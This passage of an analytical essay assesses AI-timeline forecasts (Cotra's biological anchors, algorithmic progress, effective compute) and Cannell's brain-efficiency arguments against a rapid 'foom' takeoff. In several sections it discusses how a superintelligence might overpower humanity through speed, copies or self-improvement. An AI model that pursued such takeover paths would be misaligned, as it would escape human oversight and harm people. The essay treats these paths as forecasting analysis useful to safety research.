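| Operations in the largest runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 follows from the other two expected figures. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the forecasting error. Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper.

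Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match the accuracy that the image-recognition network AlexNet reached in 2012. The amount halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because she thought researchers would improve faster on a simple, well-defined test than on something as broad as TAI. Alexander thinks the opposite is true, arguing that by 2020 researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for recognising images, while language models still had plenty.

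She also capped how much algorithms could improve by 2100, at a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and 1,000 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors. Tripling every year for six years gives an improvement of about 700 times, so progress has already passed the lower cap and nearly reached the higher one.

Most recent estimates put algorithmic progress at roughly three times a year. Epoch AI uses that figure for improvements in training techniques and data, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about three and four. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing level of ability with less computing, and it includes the training that models get after they have learned from text.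 Catching up may well be easier than making the first advance, so the higher figures don't necessarily apply to the most capable models.

The faster growth rate makes the forecast date much earlier. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34, which is 11 orders of magnitude more. Effective compute would take 20 years to increase that much if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but less than 11 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's own median was later than 2040 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AI that could automate the whole economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. The date moved to about 2030 only after Crox also updated the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate.

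Nothing has tested the anchors yet, so Alexander is too generous when he concludes that they held up well and that one bad estimate spoiled the forecast. Computing would have grown just as fast if Cotra had based her targets on something other than biology, and nobody will know which target was right until transformative AI arrives. Alexander notes that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one hardly changes the result, and says this may have been luck.

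Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s, but so far the reason has differed from the one he gave. Most of the progress came from larger training runs and steady improvements to existing methods. The closest thing to a new method is training models to reason at length before they answer, which became important in 2024. Alexander doesn't think this change was large enough to count. But it improved AI by increasing the computing that models use after training, which Cotra's forecast didn't track, so it is partly the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind.

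### The anchors and the training runs of 2026

Leading developers no longer publish how much computing they use, but Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If training computation has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the figure for 2026 is 7 × 10^26, so the largest runs of the year probably used between that and a few times 10^27. Evolution performed that many operations in a few minutes, by Cotra's estimate.

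Those runs used at least 700 times the roughly 10^24 operations that a brain performs by the age of 32. If machines had learned as efficiently as people, far smaller runs would have been enough.

Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020, so the right comparison is with effective compute. Starting from GPT-3's figure, six years of growth at 10.7 times a year gives about 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Effective compute in 2026 | Years left at 10.7 times a year |
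| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 50 times higher | Passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20 times lower | 1 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6,000 times lower | 4 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 60,000 times lower | 5 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 200 million times lower | 8 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 200 billion times lower | 11 |

The last column is not a forecast, because companies can't keep increasing their spending at this rate for a decade. If the largest runs stop growing, improvements that depend on scale will probably slow too. The figure for effective compute is also uncertain. If algorithms had improved 16-fold a year during 2024 and 2025, as in MIRI's lower estimate, effective compute would be about 28 times higher and would already have passed the short-horizon anchor.

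Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest tasks that AI can usually complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. By early 2026 these took hours, and by December the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more. AI had therefore gone well beyond tasks lasting seconds without becoming transformative.

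Cotra's horizon is how long a model runs before it gets feedback during training, which can be much shorter than the tasks it later does. Language models learned mainly by predicting the next word, with feedback after every word, and they can now do a day's work. This is some evidence that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer tasks, as Cotra thought they might. If so, the short-horizon anchor is more plausible than it was in 2020.

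## Whether an efficient brain would limit machine intelligence

Cotra's anchors use the brain to estimate when machines will match people, and Cannell also uses it to estimate what will happen afterwards. He argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than the practical limit, chips could improve by roughly that factor after machines reach human level. At past rates that would take perhaps two decades, but it might happen much faster if AI systems designed better chips. If the brain is already close to the limit, engineers will use up most of the possible improvement by matching it, leaving little room for a sudden takeoff.

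Cannell also concludes that if the brain is efficient, human-level AI should become feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. Cannell expects this AI to resemble the brain, because any machine that thinks efficiently would have to work in much the same way. Developers would then have to educate their machines rather like children, and psychology might help more than abstract mathematics in making them safe.

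*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes that the brain uses close to the least possible energy for each operation. But even if it did, much smaller brains probably would too. The cortical neurons that come within 24% of the minimum sodium for a spike are from rodents, and someone who had measured only mice might have concluded that brains had little room to improve. Humans have similar cortical cells but think far better than mice, partly because they have more than a thousand times as many of them.

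### What a gigawatt can run

A limit on efficiency restricts how much thinking a machine can do per watt, but not how many watts it can use. A large power station produces about a gigawatt, enough to run 50 million machines that each match the brain and use 20 watts, as it does. Machines with a hundredth of the brain's efficiency would need 2,000 watts each, and the same power station would run 500,000 of them. If they worked day and night, they would work as many hours as two million people with 40-hour weeks.

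Today's chips may already do better than that. At its rated speed, Nvidia's B200 would use about 440 watts for every 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. A gigawatt could then power the equivalent of 2.2 million brains, not counting cooling. That number would be 220 million at the low end of Carlsmith's range (10^13) and 22,000 at the high end (10^17).

Electricity is also cheap compared with skilled labour. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running a machine continuously for a year costs about $880 if it draws one kilowatt and about $18 if it draws 20 watts. A company that pays a programmer $100,000 a year has little reason to care about the difference.

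Cannell accepts that extra power can make up for inefficiency in early human-level AI. *Brain Efficiency* estimated that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized network on about 1,000 graphics processors within a month, for about $1 million. It also suggested that the world could support billions of such agents at a kilowatt each without generating dramatically more power. That seems optimistic, since one billion would draw a terawatt, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates.

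In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that energy becomes a much tighter constraint for a superintelligence, an AI that could overpower humanity. It would need more intelligence than humanity has, and therefore more computing. Eight billion brains use 160 gigawatts. Machines using a kilowatt per brain-equivalent would need 8 terawatts to match them, more than twice the world's electricity.

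This calculation assumes that an AI would have to match everyone's thinking at once. Most of that thinking goes on ordinary life, and people rarely combine it against a single opponent. Small groups with better technology have often defeated far larger ones. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. (Disease and local allies also helped the conquistadors a great deal.)

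### One very large brain or many copies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered Cannell that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". The birth canal doesn't limit a machine's size, but a larger network needs more training. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, training data should grow in proportion to the number of weights.

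Another commenter applied this rule to a guess that human-level AI would take 10^28 operations to train. A network 10,000 times as large would also need 10,000 times as much data, so training it would take 10^36 operations, about a billion times as many as the largest training runs of 2026. Long before anyone could afford such a run, smaller AI systems would probably have passed human ability and taken over much of people's work.

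A developer can avoid this by training a model once and then running as many copies as the hardware allows. A model can also learn from far more experience than a person gets in one lifetime. Cannell estimates that GPT-4 learned from more than 100 human lifetimes' worth of data in about three months, roughly 10,000 times faster than a person could have lived through it. Copies share the same blind spots, however, so a thousand of them may add less than a thousand different experts would.

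A machine could also think faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if reproducing the effect of one spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

That estimate is reasonable for circuits with the connections built in, but graphics processors have to fetch their weights from memory. A B200 holds 192 gigabytes and can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, or its whole memory about 42 times a second. Storing the 10^15 bits that Cannell attributes to the brain would take about 650 of these chips. If the network had to reread every weight every 10 milliseconds, as a simulated brain might, it would run at less than half the brain's speed. Today's language models can write faster than people because they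 are much smaller than the brain and often use only some of their weights for each word.

Speed helps most with tasks in which every step depends on the one before, such as long calculations. Even if the brain uses the best algorithms for slow neurons, there may be others that need less computation overall but take too many steps in a row for the brain to run.

Engineers can also choose what to improve. *The Problem*, from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that people are very far from optimal at some abilities science depends on, such as mental arithmetic, because evolution didn't select brains for science. A developer can reward a model directly for correct proofs or working programs, and the model doesn't have to use any of its capacity to find food or a mate.

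### The takeoff that Cannell was arguing against

Cannell expects AI to become much smarter than humans, mainly by running faster on far more power, but argues against a particular kind of takeoff, often called "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) defines this as an AI going from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

In Cannell's account of this scenario, developers first create an AI slightly smarter than people. The AI rewrites its own code, and the smarter version does the same. When the software improvements run out, the AI builds molecular machines that make vastly better computers. Cannell agrees that the first step may happen. Physical limits matter most for the last step, because molecular machines can't be a million times more efficient than cells if cells already work close to those limits.

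Habryka's factory-sized brain needs ordinary hardware instead, and Cannell replied that this takes time and money. In 2023 Cannell estimated that a gigawatt could power about a million graphics processors, but that a data centre of that size would probably cost more than $100 billion. Cannell also said that Nvidia was producing fewer than 100,000 high-end processors a year, which was far too low, since the research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million in the third quarter of 2023 alone. At that rate, Nvidia would still have needed about six months to produce a million processors, so nobody could have assembled them in days.

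Habryka's other reply was that an AI can't change the thermodynamic efficiency of the chips it is already running on, so thermodynamics has no bearing on a takeoff through software. This is correct, because a better program does the same job with fewer operations, however much energy each operation takes. Cannell accepted that the main disagreement was over how much software could still improve. He expected only some improvement, because he thought neural networks were already an efficient way to approximate ideal reasoning from evidence.

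The record since 2020 suggests that there was a lot of room. The roughly 700-fold gain from better algorithms owed nothing to better chips.

But a gain of about three times a year is still far too slow for foom. At that rate, a millionfold improvement takes 12.6 years. To achieve it in a week, researchers would have to work about 650 times faster, and they would still have to wait for training runs that last weeks or months. A takeoff in days therefore looks unlikely, however efficient the brain is. A takeoff over one or two years would require research to be only about 6 to 13 times faster, and Cannell's argument about energy doesn't rule that out.

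### Do improvements get harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His argument doesn't depend on claims about the brain. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. Fast growth often stops. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend in world population and got an infinite population by 2026.

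Growth may slow partly because researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond, where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because research spending rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in productivity.

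Bottlenecks can also slow growth. If a tenth of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest improves. For AI, the slow part might be building chip factories or power stations.

Thorstad's final reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and protein-folding predictions.

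These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but they don't suggest that progress will stop near human level. A linear gain in chess rating is enough for a program to far surpass people. On the usual scale, a player who leads by 400 rating points should score ten times as much as the opponent. A program that equalled the world champion and then gained 100 rating points a year would have that lead in four years. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and accepts that falling research productivity may not prevent modest advances beyond what we know now.

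The history of chips also leaves open whether AI research would speed up. Semiconductor companies had to recruit and train people, while an AI developer could add researchers by running more copies of a model. Progress would accelerate if the number of researchers grew faster than the problems got harder. But those researchers would need computers for their experiments, and a shortage of computers could then limit progress.

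### Is there a ceiling near human ability?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence has limits. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another supplement to their book, they accept that AI can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but see no reason for these to fall close to human ability. Human brains have limitations that machines don't share, and people still surpassed chimpanzees by a huge margin.

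Language models might level off near human ability because they learn mostly from what people have written. A model that only imitates human experts has no obvious way to become much better than the best of them. This matters less when a computer can check answers, because developers can then reward the model for correct solutions that nobody has written down.

Go is the clearest example. According to MIRI, AlphaGo Zero learned the game from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days, without training on any human games. In about a year, Go programs as a whole went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Any ceiling on ability at Go is well above human level. But a Go program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time, which isn't possible in most work.

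### Limits that come from the problem

Some limits would hold for any mind. An ordinary adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful person.

Other problems are too hard for anyone to solve exactly. As reggieraye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, the number of possible solutions to many problems in scheduling, planning and simulation grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If every extra task doubles the time an exact method needs, a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more tasks, because 2^20 is about a million. Most computer scientists believe no fast exact method exists for the hardest of these problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. This limit matters less in practice, because a company rarely needs the perfect schedule and a cleverer machine may find a better approximate one.

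Chaos limits predictions. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If they double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy would require starting measurements about 1,000 times as precise (2^10), and no amount of intelligence could produce that precision from the same thermometers.

Experiments can also take a long time. If doctors have to follow patients for five years to learn whether a drug is safe, thinking faster won't shorten the trial. A more intelligent researcher could still choose a more promising drug, run several trials at once or learn more from each result.

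These limits affect how much a more intelligent machine could gain in each field, but they don't create a ceiling at human level, because people face them too. The gain might be small in long-range weather forecasting and moderate in medicine. It should be larger in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to this problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal AI system proved that a smooth flow can break down, and includes a version of the proof that a computer can check. The proof shows that the speed of a fluid under a smooth outside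 force can become infinite in a finite time.

TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) says the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, as much as 440 people do in a year at 2,000 hours each. If each agent drew a kilowatt, Cannell's old estimate for a brain-sized agent, the team would have drawn 10 megawatts, a hundredth of a large power station's output, and used about $88,000 of electricity. Ten thousand human brains would have used a fiftieth as much energy. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures, but if they are anything like these, poor energy efficiency was no obstacle to solving a problem that carries a $1 million prize.

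The number of agents can't be the whole explanation, because 10,000 copies of a much weaker model such as GPT-3 would not have found the proof. The agents had to be good enough for their combined work to make progress. It also helped that mathematicians can divide a proof into parts and check each one, which makes it possible to pick out a few useful results from thousands of failed attempts. Running 10,000 agents might help much less in a field where they had to wait for experiments or couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones.

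Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result was controversial, but the AI agents produced a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

### Have machines become more like brains?

Cannell expected AI to become more like the brain as it improved, and some of today's designs fit that forecast. The leading systems are neural networks, and many use only a small part of the network at a time, much as only a small share of the brain's neurons fire at any moment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses about 3% of its weights for each token. Chips can now run models with 4-bit weights, close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse.

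In other ways the machines are very different from brains. They learn by backpropagation, which neurons probably can't do exactly, and they train on about 100,000 times as many words as a teenager has encountered. The largest have a few trillion weights, far fewer than the 10^14 Cannell forecast. *Brain Efficiency* counts the success of neural networks as evidence that AI is copying the brain. Almost any neural network would confirm the forecast by that standard, so the differences in size and training data are a better test.

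Cannell's prediction that human-level AI would arrive near the end of Moore's law is harder to judge. Cannell used a model by Ralph Cavin and colleagues to estimate that conventional graphics processors could become only about three times as energy-efficient as those of 2021. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200 already does 2.9 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the A100, the company's leading AI chip in 2021. Some of that gain probably came from better circuit design rather than better transistors, so being close to Cannell's estimated limit doesn't mean that progress is about to stop.

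If chips are close to their limits just as AI is matching people at many kinds of work, the timing fits Cannell's forecast, but it could easily be a coincidence. Training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved, because companies have spent far more on training. If companies had spent the money ten years later, similar AI would probably have arrived later, even though the brain would be just as efficient.

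Cannell's forecast also includes neuromorphic hardware, chips that store weights where they use them, as synapses do, but most AI still runs on processors that fetch weights from separate memory. Cannell doesn't expect neuromorphic chips to be practical until Moore's law has mostly ended, so their rarity in 2026 isn't evidence against the forecast. Neuromorphic chips would become more attractive if ordinary chips stopped getting more efficient and electricity became a larger share of the cost of running AI.
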